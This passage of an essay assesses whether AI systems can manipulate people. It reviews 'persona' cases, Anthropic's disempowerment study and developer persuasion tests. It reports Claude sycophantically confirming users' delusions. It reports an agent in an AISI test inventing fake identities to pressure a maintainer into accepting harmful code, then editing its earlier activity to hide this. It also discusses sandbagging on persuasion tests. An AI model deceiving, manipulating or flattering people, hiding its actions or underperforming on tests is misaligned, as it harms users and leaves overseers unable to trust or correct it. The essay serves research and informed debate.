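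Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. That was more than three weeks before the sycophantic update, so she thinks an earlier update, on 27 March, is more likely to be responsible. Some users credited ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats with helping their AI to awaken, but ChatGPT gained that ability on 10 April, after the increase had begun. Nearly all the cases seemed to start with GPT-4o.

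The personas had much in common. They wrote about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and many users helped them set up websites or discussion groups. Some users published short texts, called "seeds", meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even with a newer version of ChatGPT. Another LessWrong post, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, lists similar signs, including a chatbot that names itself, often "Nova", and encourages the user to share its experiences. The similarity between strangers' chatbots suggests that the pattern comes partly from the model.

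The people affected ranged from grandmothers to successful software developers. Lopez judged the strongest predictors to be use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis; mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; and an interest in mysticism. This fits the view that prior vulnerability matters a great deal. But she started from accounts that already showed the pattern, without a comparison group, so we can't tell from her survey how much any of these factors raises the risk. People who post about their AI on Reddit may also differ from those who don't.

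Lopez compares the personas to parasites and points out that biological parasites needn't intend to harm their hosts. In a simpler version of this comparison, texts that lead people to republish them will become common whether or not anything intends it, as happened with chain letters. Lopez goes further, treating the persona as an agent separate from the model that produces it and its talk about spirals as a sincere interest. The posts aren't enough to show whether she is right, because a model continuing a mystical story would write much the same things.

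A reader objected that users who help a persona spread may believe they are helping a being in trouble, and so be misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Lopez replied that people who merely believe their AI is a conscious friend don't worry her, and accepted that a reader might think she hadn't shown enough harm. Most cases seemed parasitic to her mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the talk of parasites has been mostly descriptive and asks what it predicts.

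### One week of ordinary conversations

Reports of striking cases don't show how common such cases are. The most systematic evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment". The paper uses this term for when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

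Anthropic illustrates disempowerment with a user who is having trouble in a relationship. Claude might agree without question that the partner is manipulative, tell the user to put self-protection before communication, or draft an angry message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

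AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as requests for technical help, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating passes even if a human chose "severe". In conversations rated moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as expressions of regret.

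| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the middle one because it includes conversations with only moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But their severe category for false beliefs includes cases where Claude made something up as well as cases where it confirmed a delusion, so 1 in 1,300 isn't the rate of delusions. The figures count conversations, while OpenAI counted users per week, so the two can't be compared directly.

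The worst conversations resembled the reported cases. In some, users described plots against them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods. Some people later ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of those who had taken on false beliefs showed no regret. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. The most common problem was Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and those beliefs usually became more extreme as the conversation went on.

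Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and accept them with little resistance. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the findings mostly support it. In nearly all the conversations where users handed over moral judgements, they actively sought Claude's verdict, and they rarely argued with it. This is very different from an AI overcoming a person's will. But a user who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for a check on their beliefs, and a chatbot that always says no does not provide one, even if the answer pleases the user.

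Users seemed pleased with these conversations, since those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward conversations that mislead people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would like and helps to train chatbots. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This neither increased nor reduced such answers much, so the model wasn't pushing Claude towards them or protecting against them.

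About 1 conversation in 300 involved a user in severe distress or crisis, and disempowerment was more common in such conversations. The researchers couldn't tell which came first, because they couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. Disempowerment also became more common in a separate sample of 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart.

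### An agent with a target

In the cases so far, chatbots influenced people without any clear sign of trying to. An incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 is different. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) tried to solve a security challenge. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

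In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

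Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it used deception to reach the goal its testers had set. By the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, it intended to change the maintainer's decision, because it would have had no reason to invent supporters if the maintainer's approval had been certain. It is less clear that it meant to deceive a real person, because AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional test.

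The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the testers' limits. But agents also broke those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

The incident is better evidence that a model will try to manipulate people than that it can succeed. The maintainer's role includes rejecting suspicious code from strangers, and a member of the public who received some of the agent's code was also suspicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI nevertheless thought that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped them. The agent also lacked the advantages of a trusted adviser.

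## Why do sceptics doubt that minds can be controlled?

Sceptics expect most people to refuse when an AI tries to get something important from them, as the open-source maintainer did with the agent's code. Few sceptics deny that AI systems can shift people's survey answers. But campaigners, advertisers, interrogators and preachers have long worked hard at changing minds, and sceptics take their many failures as evidence that people are difficult to control.

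### Campaigns persuade few voters

Election campaigns in the United States have money, professional staff and a strong incentive to find whatever works. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of campaign contact and advertising, mostly field experiments, with nine new studies of their own. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero. Their best guess was that it persuaded 1 in 800 voters, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence was 1 in 175. At those rates, a campaign that contacted a million voters would gain about 1,250 votes, or about 5,700 on the optimistic estimate.

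The nine new studies tested conversations on the doorstep, which Kalla and Broockman expected to work better than letters or phone calls. Working America, a canvassing organization, first recruited voters by post to take online surveys on many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then gave some voters a persuasive message and others an unrelated one. They asked voters which issue mattered most to them and tailored the pitch to the answer. Nearly all the studies still found no effect on how people voted.

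Television advertising is little more persuasive. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 34,000 people either advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign or one for car insurance. Across 59 experiments, the political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is roughly a tenth of what AI systems achieved in conversations about policy in 2026. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions. Online advertising seems no different. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements seen more than 1.1 million times changed the vote little.

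Coppock and colleagues also looked for people or circumstances that made advertisements much more effective, and found little sign of either. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and attacks worked about as well as praise. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, Vavreck said, "There are no game-changers." According to the article, advertisements have larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races, such as House races.

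However, Kalla and Broockman's explanation for their result suggests it wouldn't hold everywhere. They think that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them choose by party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. They also persuaded people many months before a general election, by about 3 percentage points on average excluding one outlying study, but this effect faded.

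A politician deciding whether to dismiss an aide also has no party label to follow. The accusation is new, and the AI adviser chooses which counterarguments the politician sees. By Kalla and Broockman's reasoning, persuasion should work unusually well under these conditions. Most people also know less about the policies in the 2026 contests than about presidential candidates, which may partly explain why the AI systems had such large effects.

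Averages can also hide a few people who are easy to persuade, although campaigns struggle to find them. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how Working America ran early experiments to find such voters and then focused on them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. An AI that talked to millions of people could run such experiments constantly.

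The campaign research is good evidence against the strong claim, because professionals with large budgets have never found a message that works on everybody, although they may not have searched very well. The research doesn't count against the weak claim, which only requires an AI to outdo human persuaders, and that is easier if they are bad at it. It counts somewhat against the middle claim when the target already has a firm view and hears from both sides. Coppock points out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that even tiny effects can matter, because they could decide a close election.

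### People evolved to be wary

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an evolutionary explanation for these failures. If speakers could easily exploit listeners, listening would have harmed our ancestors, and natural selection would have favoured people who ignored what they were told. Mercier argues that people instead evolved to check what they hear. They compare a message with what they already believe, look for reasons to accept it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. In his view, propaganda mostly succeeds by telling people what they are already inclined to accept.

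Mercier also argues that people often profess beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 many people endorsed an online story that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring. One man, Edgar Maddison Welch, went there with a rifle to free the children, but almost no one else attempted a rescue. If stated beliefs influence behaviour so little, experiments that measure them may exaggerate the danger.

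A participant in the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued from evolution that human persuaders should be harder for AI to surpass than human mathematicians, because persuading others has helped people to reproduce for a very long time and doing advanced mathematics has not. The participant wasn't confident, because language models could already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court. The 2026 contests have since shown that any human advantage in typed argument is gone.

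Evolution might still have made listeners better at resisting persuasion as it made speakers better at persuading. But any such defences evolved against human speakers, and some of the signs people use to judge a speaker may mislead them about an AI. For example, a long, careful reply shows effort when a person writes it, but a language model can produce one in seconds. People's defences can also fail against other people, since they sometimes fall in love with someone they know is bad for them. These cases don't show that anyone can make a chosen person fall in love, though, and the strong claim requires that kind of control.

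Mercier's account is least reassuring about trusted advisers. If people sensibly trust a source that has been competent and helpful, they will trust an AI that has given good advice for years, and will be more likely to believe its occasional lies. His argument therefore counts against the strong claim but not much against the middle one. His point about behaviour is reassuring about the public as a whole, but some plots need only one person like Welch.

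### Attempts at mind control have mostly failed

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950 through Edward Hunter, an American journalist who wrote about political indoctrination in China. Brainwashing seemed to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War made propaganda for their captors or falsely confessed to germ warfare. When the war ended, about 3,600 Americans returned in the main prisoner exchange and 21 refused to go home. Most of the 21 eventually came back.

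Researchers who interviewed former prisoners found little sign of a secret technique. Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, who studied communist interrogation for the US government, reported in 1956 that it relied on isolation, exhaustion and fear, methods police forces had used for centuries. The psychologist Edgar Schein found that many prisoners had cooperated with their captors in some way but few had adopted the captors' beliefs.

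The Central Intelligence Agency spent years looking for a way to control minds. From 1953, its MKUltra programme tested LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and other methods, often on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Its researchers seriously harmed some of their subjects but found no reliable way to control anyone. The agency destroyed most of the records in 1973, so outsiders can't check everything it tried.

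Religious recruitment is a closer parallel to AI persuasion, because it relies more on conversation and company than on force. In the 1970s many people accused the Unification Church (the "Moonies") of brainwashing recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in Britain in 1979. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. These guests had accepted an invitation and spent days among friendly believers, so they were probably easier to recruit than most people.

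This record counts heavily against the idea that people already know how to control minds and an AI would only have to apply the method better. It is weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried. The CIA's drugs and shocks were crude, and nobody tailored them to each person the way an AI could tailor a conversation at every turn. Barker's figures are also less reassuring if an AI needs only a few recruits. Forty committed followers out of 1,000 guests would be plenty for the scenario in which an AI backs several ambitious people and waits for one to succeed.

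The Korean confessions also show that captors could get people to act without changing what they believed. That required threats and physical suffering, which conversation alone can't provide. But the middle claim requires only that people act, and an AI adviser might get someone to act by deceiving them without converting them.

### A persuader needs an audience

Another objection is that influence depends less on how good a message is than on how many people notice it. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay use this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, which examines predictions that generative AI would ruin elections. People have limited attention and already come across far more political content than they can read. Large amounts of well-written propaganda might therefore compete mostly with other propaganda.

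Suppose a campaign persuades 1% of voters to spend 14 minutes talking to an AI, and the conversation moves each of them by 13 points. The average across all voters moves by only 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the 2026 follow-up, less than 0.02 points will remain after ten months. Getting the other 99% to listen would probably do more for the campaign than doubling the AI's persuasiveness.

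It is hard to hold people's attention even when they have agreed to give it. Coppock and colleagues ran weekly surveys on a panel of people who had agreed to take surveys, and an average of 42% of those who started a survey didn't finish it.

This objection is strongest for outsiders who have to find an audience, and weaker for chatbots, which already have one. People who ask a chatbot for news or advice give it their attention voluntarily, and Simon and Altay report growing concern about this. A company that changed what its chatbot said about an election would reach its users without buying advertisements, and so would a misaligned model in the same product.

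The need for exposure therefore limits some of the scenarios in which AI makes the public reason worse. It hardly limits a trusted AI adviser that its target consults every day, or an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper whose job is to read what it writes. It also isn't evidence against the weak or strong claims, because both are about what happens once somebody is listening.

### Models get little practice on people

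A program can become superhuman at chess by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Some sceptics point out that language models get almost no comparable practice at persuading people. They learn about people from text and from training that rewards replies people are likely to prefer. This might teach a model to predict what someone will say or believe without teaching it how to change that person's mind.

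To train a model's social skills, a developer could pay people to interact with it, which would be expensive, or let it practise on other models, which may not react as people do. Sceptics therefore expect even very advanced systems to have rather poor social skills. They admit they could be wrong if general intelligence brings social skill with it, or if an AI's greater knowledge lets it persuade people without much social skill.

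The 2026 contests fit that last possibility fairly well. Nobody had trained the winning systems on millions of attempts to persuade, and their advantage seems to have come from making many factual claims quickly. When researchers trained models to persuade, the gain was modest. The weak claim came true despite the lack of practice, but that lack might explain why the systems were no better than champion debaters when their messages were short and slow.

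AI companies could also get practice data more easily than the sceptics assume. People often ask chatbots about politics or personal decisions, and some eventually say they have been convinced. A company could compare how many messages different models needed to convince people. Conversation logs alone wouldn't show which replies changed someone's mind, because the person might have been about to agree anyway, but a company could test this by randomly assigning different replies to users. OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings in training, so companies already learn from users' reactions, even if they aren't trying to make their models persuasive.

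Slow influence is harder to practise, because each result takes a long time to arrive and the next official may be quite different. An AI is therefore less likely to become skilled at the long manipulations in the middle claim. But the adviser scenario does not require special skill at persuasion, since being useful earns trust and developers constantly train models to be useful. The lack of practice weakens the strong claim more, because that claim requires an extraordinary skill that nobody has found a way to practise.

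### The 2025 forecast

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, while people remain in control. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". Their forecast doesn't cover persuasion in general.

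Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical partly because they think human abilities may already be near the limit in many areas. They accepted that machines are far better at chess, where speed matters a great deal, but thought that many other outcomes are partly unpredictable, so greater intelligence would add little. They also questioned the evidence from persuasion tests. In many of these, people only had to say whether they believed something, and in others they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that such tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could persuade people to do something dangerous.

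A reply written the following year, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the forecast baseless and says that events are already falsifying it. Its evidence includes the study in which GPT-4 out-argued ordinary people, suicides linked to chatbots, and the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a companion on the app Replika. But the human debaters in the study weren't trained persuaders, and their listeners had nothing at stake. Chail told his companion that he was an assassin, and it answered with approval. It may have encouraged him, but this is poor evidence that a chatbot can talk an unwilling person into a crime. It is also unclear how far chatbots caused the suicides.

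The 2026 contests are better evidence. They show that AI can outdo trained people at persuasion, at least in typed conversations with strangers, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower forecast. Donors in the charity experiment could lose at most £1, less than in the tests Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized. The human persuaders also worked alone and without AI tools, so the experiments didn't test the teams included in the forecast. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed, which fits the view that machines win through speed where people are otherwise near the limit of what is possible.

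*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers the argument about limits with examples where speed wasn't the obstacle. Attempts to predict the structure of proteins had stalled at around 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Anyone who thought 40% was close to the limit would have been wrong. However, researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions against known structures, and persuasion offers far fewer clear results to learn from.

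Other sceptics argue for a human limit by pointing to politics. Famous politicians have usually risen to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, so their success may owe more to timing than to extraordinary talent. Believers in superhuman persuasion reply that different persuaders work on different people, and an AI could combine their methods. If ten kinds of persuader could each win over a random 10% of people, about 65% would be open to at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true figure would be lower, because people who resist one persuader probably tend to resist others, and the AI would have to work out which approach suited whom. The 2026 contests offer little support for the idea, since skilled persuaders hardly differed in how far they moved people.

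### Refusing to listen, and a sceptic who changed sides

The simplest objection is that people don't have to listen. They can close the chat window, ask a friend or get a second opinion from a rival AI. People on forums that debate this subject joke that a rock painted with the words "never talk to anyone" resists every persuader. One forum user thought the average person was closer to such a rock than to the forums' open-minded ideal.

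Refusing is easy when a stranger asks for something odd, but much harder when the persuader also gives people good medical advice and legal help and does half of their work. People also have to notice that there is something to refuse. Those who expect superhuman persuasion to feel like hypnosis may not recognize it if it feels like an ordinary conversation in which they realize they were wrong.

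The blogger Dynomight came to take AI persuasion more seriously, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* lists the mistakes Dynomight admits to. Dynomight now thinks that people are easier to persuade than the blogger had assumed, and that a very capable AI would be everywhere, so it would have plenty of time to earn trust. Dynomight also thinks that such an AI could be completely honest and candid, and that opting out would be painful when everyone else was using it.

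These points answer several of the objections above. An AI that is everywhere doesn't have to compete for attention. Candour matters because Mercier's checks rely on signs of bad intentions, and an honest AI would show none. The last two points make the AI harder to refuse, because people would lose a lot by giving it up and friends asked for a second opinion might already have consulted it.

Complete honesty would limit what the AI could do, though. It could still select its evidence, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but a candid AI would explain the selection, so people could allow for it. If it still convinced nearly everyone, the most likely explanation might be that it was right. The remaining danger is an AI that stays candid only until it expects to gain more from a lie than it might lose in trust.

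Dynomight's reversal rests on reasoning about a future AI, not on new measurements, so it should sway other sceptics only as far as they find that reasoning convincing. The argument supports the middle claim well, since that claim already assumes access, trust and time. It does little for the strong claim, because an AI that needs months of useful service and a society that depends on it isn't changing minds through conversation alone. A sceptic could accept all five points and still believe that no stranger in a chat window could talk them into betraying a colleague.

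## Why is the strong claim hard to test?

It is hard to prove this sceptic right or wrong because the strong claim is about what a far more capable AI could do to almost anyone. Researchers can only test existing AI systems on volunteers, whom they must not seriously harm.

No existing system is far more intelligent than humans, which limits what any result can show. Leading models lost their advantage over champion debaters when they had to write short, slow messages. This is evidence against mind hacking by those models, but people who expect the ability to appear only far above human intelligence would have predicted the same result. The AI-box games have the same limitation because a person plays the AI, and most players have kept their conversations secret.

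Even if a researcher had such a system, the direct test would be to try to make people act gravely against their own interests, and Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They invented the charities, investment funds and health supplements in their studies, and didn't let participants leave the browser window to look the charities up. If an act is safe enough to ask of volunteers, they usually don't mind it much, so persuading them to do it is a poor guide to whether they could be persuaded to do something they would resist.

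Researchers can partly get round this by faking the harm. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people gave someone what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, up to 450 volts, because an experimenter told them to continue. The shocks were fake, but the participants were distressed, and ethics boards have since become much stricter. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, he stopped everyone at 150 volts. Milgram's result shows that a few firm sentences can lead ordinary people to do something they believe is seriously harmful. But those sentences came from a scientist in a laboratory, and about a third of the participants still refused to go all the way to 450 volts.

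Experiments also tend to lose the people who would resist most. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded participants who failed an automated check that they were engaging with the study. This is sensible for measuring the effect of a conversation, but refusing to engage is the simplest way to resist persuasion. Losing these people matters little for the weak claim, which is about averages, but much more for the strong claim, which is about almost anyone.

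Finally, people may not know that an AI has manipulated them. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the model secretly favoured one of two funds. Participants were asked whether the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, and they rated their agreement at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was the same whether or not the researchers had told the model to use manipulative techniques. Participants had little reason to be suspicious, because they thought they were trying out an investment platform.

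An experiment with a control group can detect influence that nobody noticed, but there is usually no control group outside experiments. Someone whom an AI manipulated may explain their change of mind as sincerely as someone who changed it for good reasons. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that manipulation is rare, but it isn't evidence of hidden manipulation either.

### Can anyone foresee what a smarter mind would say?

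Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a more careful version of the argument that our failure to imagine a persuasive message proves little. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves.

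In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, so people wouldn't recognize that its strategy was good even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The equivalent in persuasion would be a message that looks harmless or pointless to everyone who checks it but still works on its target.

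Applied to the strong claim, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind much more intelligent than ours would find strategies that we couldn't foresee.
2. Persuasion is complicated enough to contain such strategies.
3. Our failure to think of a message that would sway a determined person is therefore hardly any evidence that no such message exists.
4. So a superintelligence could sway almost any determined person.

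Critics reply that the same reasoning would justify any claim about superintelligence. For example, we can't foresee how a superintelligence would persuade a stone to move, but that is no reason to think it could.

The proponents are right that we can infer little from our failure to think of a message. But their conclusion also requires that a suitable message exists for nearly every person, and that the AI could find it with the information it has. We can know the limits of what an agent can achieve without knowing what it will do. For example, we would know that a strong chess program with only a king left against a king and queen couldn't win, even though we couldn't predict each of its moves.

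Yudkowsky accepts that uncontainability depends on the domain, and that extra intelligence doesn't help against a competent player of noughts and crosses. He adds that every game takes place in the real world, so a machine that reached the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent. That is a good reason to worry about AI in general, and it supports the middle claim, in which the AI can do more than talk. It doesn't support the strong claim, which allows only conversation.

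The strong claim is less arbitrary than the claim about the stone, and the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. People do change their minds in conversation, and AI systems have become better at changing them than human experts. Persuasion also has few known limits as firm as the rules of chess. Even an air conditioner, which would have baffled people in the eleventh century, can't run without energy. There is a similarly strict limit on how often honest evidence can persuade someone, but it applies only to listeners who reason perfectly. The strong claim is therefore possible, and the trend gives it some support, but the argument about unforeseeable strategies adds almost nothing to its probability.

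Whether the strong claim can be tested depends on what its supporters expect to see along the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. They think current AI systems had a 50% chance of beating champion debaters, even with short, slow messages, if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The AI systems only tied, so this person should lower their estimate to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 14%. A win would have raised it to about 38%.

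Someone who thinks the result was equally likely whether or not the strong claim is true can stay at 20%. But they would also have had to stay at 20% if the AI systems had won, and they can't cite any other success of current systems as evidence unless they explain why that success is more likely if the strong claim is true. Supporters who count only the favourable results are making the mistake that critics accuse them of.

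Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made the claim without evidence on 19 October 2026, when he predicted on X that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". In gaming, to one-shot an opponent is to defeat them with a single attack. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), he named no system that could do this and described no case of it. He also didn't say what being one-shotted would involve or when it would happen, so no observation could contradict him. A testable version might be that by the end of 2028, a single message from an AI will get most people to give up a $100 deposit that they had promised to keep.

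### How developers test for manipulation

Developers test their models for narrower kinds of manipulation, often with another AI system as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published with the model in February 2025, describes two such tests.

In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more than any other model. But it often asked for only $2 or $3, and deep research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, obtained the largest share of the money, at 21%. The ranking can therefore depend on whether one counts payments or dollars. A con artist who got $3 in 57% of conversations would collect only 1.7% of the money. Skill at getting small payments would be useful for defrauding millions of people of small sums, but getting one official to do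 something grave is more like obtaining the whole $100.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, and the tested model loses if GPT-4o can then guess the word. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's page on its own version of the test lists earlier results from OpenAI of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1. A rerun for that page produced 35%, but with only 20 conversations, its margin of error is about 21 percentage points.

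These results don't show that a model that does well against GPT-4o would also do well against people. GPT-4o loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money, and a model might beat it by exploiting quirks that people don't share, such as a chatbot's strong tendency to help. OpenAI was already reconsidering its approach, because the real influence campaigns it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which neither game includes. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, which tracks dangerous abilities, says it uses MakeMeSay mainly because OpenAI did, and calls for regular tests on people. At one point the page had gone 13 months without a new result.

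Google DeepMind does test on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of new models on these methods, and it has attached an exploratory capability threshold to them. Participants talked to the model for at least five exchanges about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, or read one-sided cards on the same subject. The table shows the percentage who did what the model or the cards promoted. The rows about changing sides include only people who initially leaned the other way.

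| What participants did | Read cards | Talked to AI with a hidden goal | Talked to AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested some of their own bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to the promoted side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up some bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

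The AI was good at changing which option people preferred, except in health. It had less effect on what they did with their money, and its effect on donations and supplement purchases could easily have been due to chance. When told to manipulate, the model did so in 30.3% of its policy replies, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal, but it was usually no more effective. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked some other group. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

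These studies still have serious weaknesses. The automated judge that counted manipulative replies was about 95% accurate on ordinary examples but only 57% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Experts hardly agreed with the judge on the difficult examples, and agreed even less with ordinary people. If people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, a low count can't show that a model is harmless. Results from India also differed from the UK and US results in most comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply in another.

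Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations with simulated participants. The model used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies when told to, more than twice the rate with real people, and in 22.3% when it only had a hidden goal. The researchers think the rate was higher probably because simulated participants behave differently. The cause isn't certain, because they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. Whatever the cause, results from simulated people may not match how a model treats real people or how real people respond.

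Developers have since tested whole campaigns as well as single conversations. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model runs an influence operation against moderators and opponents on a simulated social media platform. In one scenario, it uses a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. This tests misuse more realistically than a codeword game does, because running a campaign takes planning as well as good writing. But because the users are simulated, the test can't show whether such a campaign would keep real people from voting.

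Anthropic ran that test on a version of the model with less safety training, because a model that refuses to take part scores low regardless of its ability. Refusal rates vary widely between models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up to an August 2025 study, tested whether models would argue for plainly harmful ideas when told to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried 35% of the time. Safety training may also explain why Gemini 3 Pro did badly in the health studies, where participants found it repetitive and unhelpful.

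Removing safety training wouldn't help if a model recognized the test and did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. There is little evidence on whether models do this in persuasion tests. *Cui bono ChatGPT 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, a study posted on a forum, asked GPT-4o about 20 decisions in AI safety, sometimes in what looked like a test and sometimes in what looked like real use. The author expected the model to push its own agenda harder in what looked like real use, but it did so less. This suggests that context affects how hard a model tries, but one small study of one model can't settle whether models sandbag.

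A misaligned AI would have a reason to hide its persuasive ability from the people deciding whether to trust it. Low scores on persuasion tests are therefore least reassuring for the systems the strong claim is about, though a high score would still be evidence of the ability. Developers could train a model to persuade, so that it would lose reward by holding back, and measure how persuasive it became. But this would require many conversations with real people and would create the ability the developers were worried about.

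### What would change the estimate

No single experiment can settle the strong claim, but several kinds of results should raise or lower confidence in it or in the middle claim.

| What researchers could study | More confidence if | Less confidence if | Claim it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have staked money or reputation on refusing | Many give in | Almost none do, even after long conversations | Both |
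| Acts with a real cost | The effect persists as the cost rises | The effect vanishes once the cost matters | Both |
| Months of contact | Repeated conversations add up | People learn to discount the AI | Middle |
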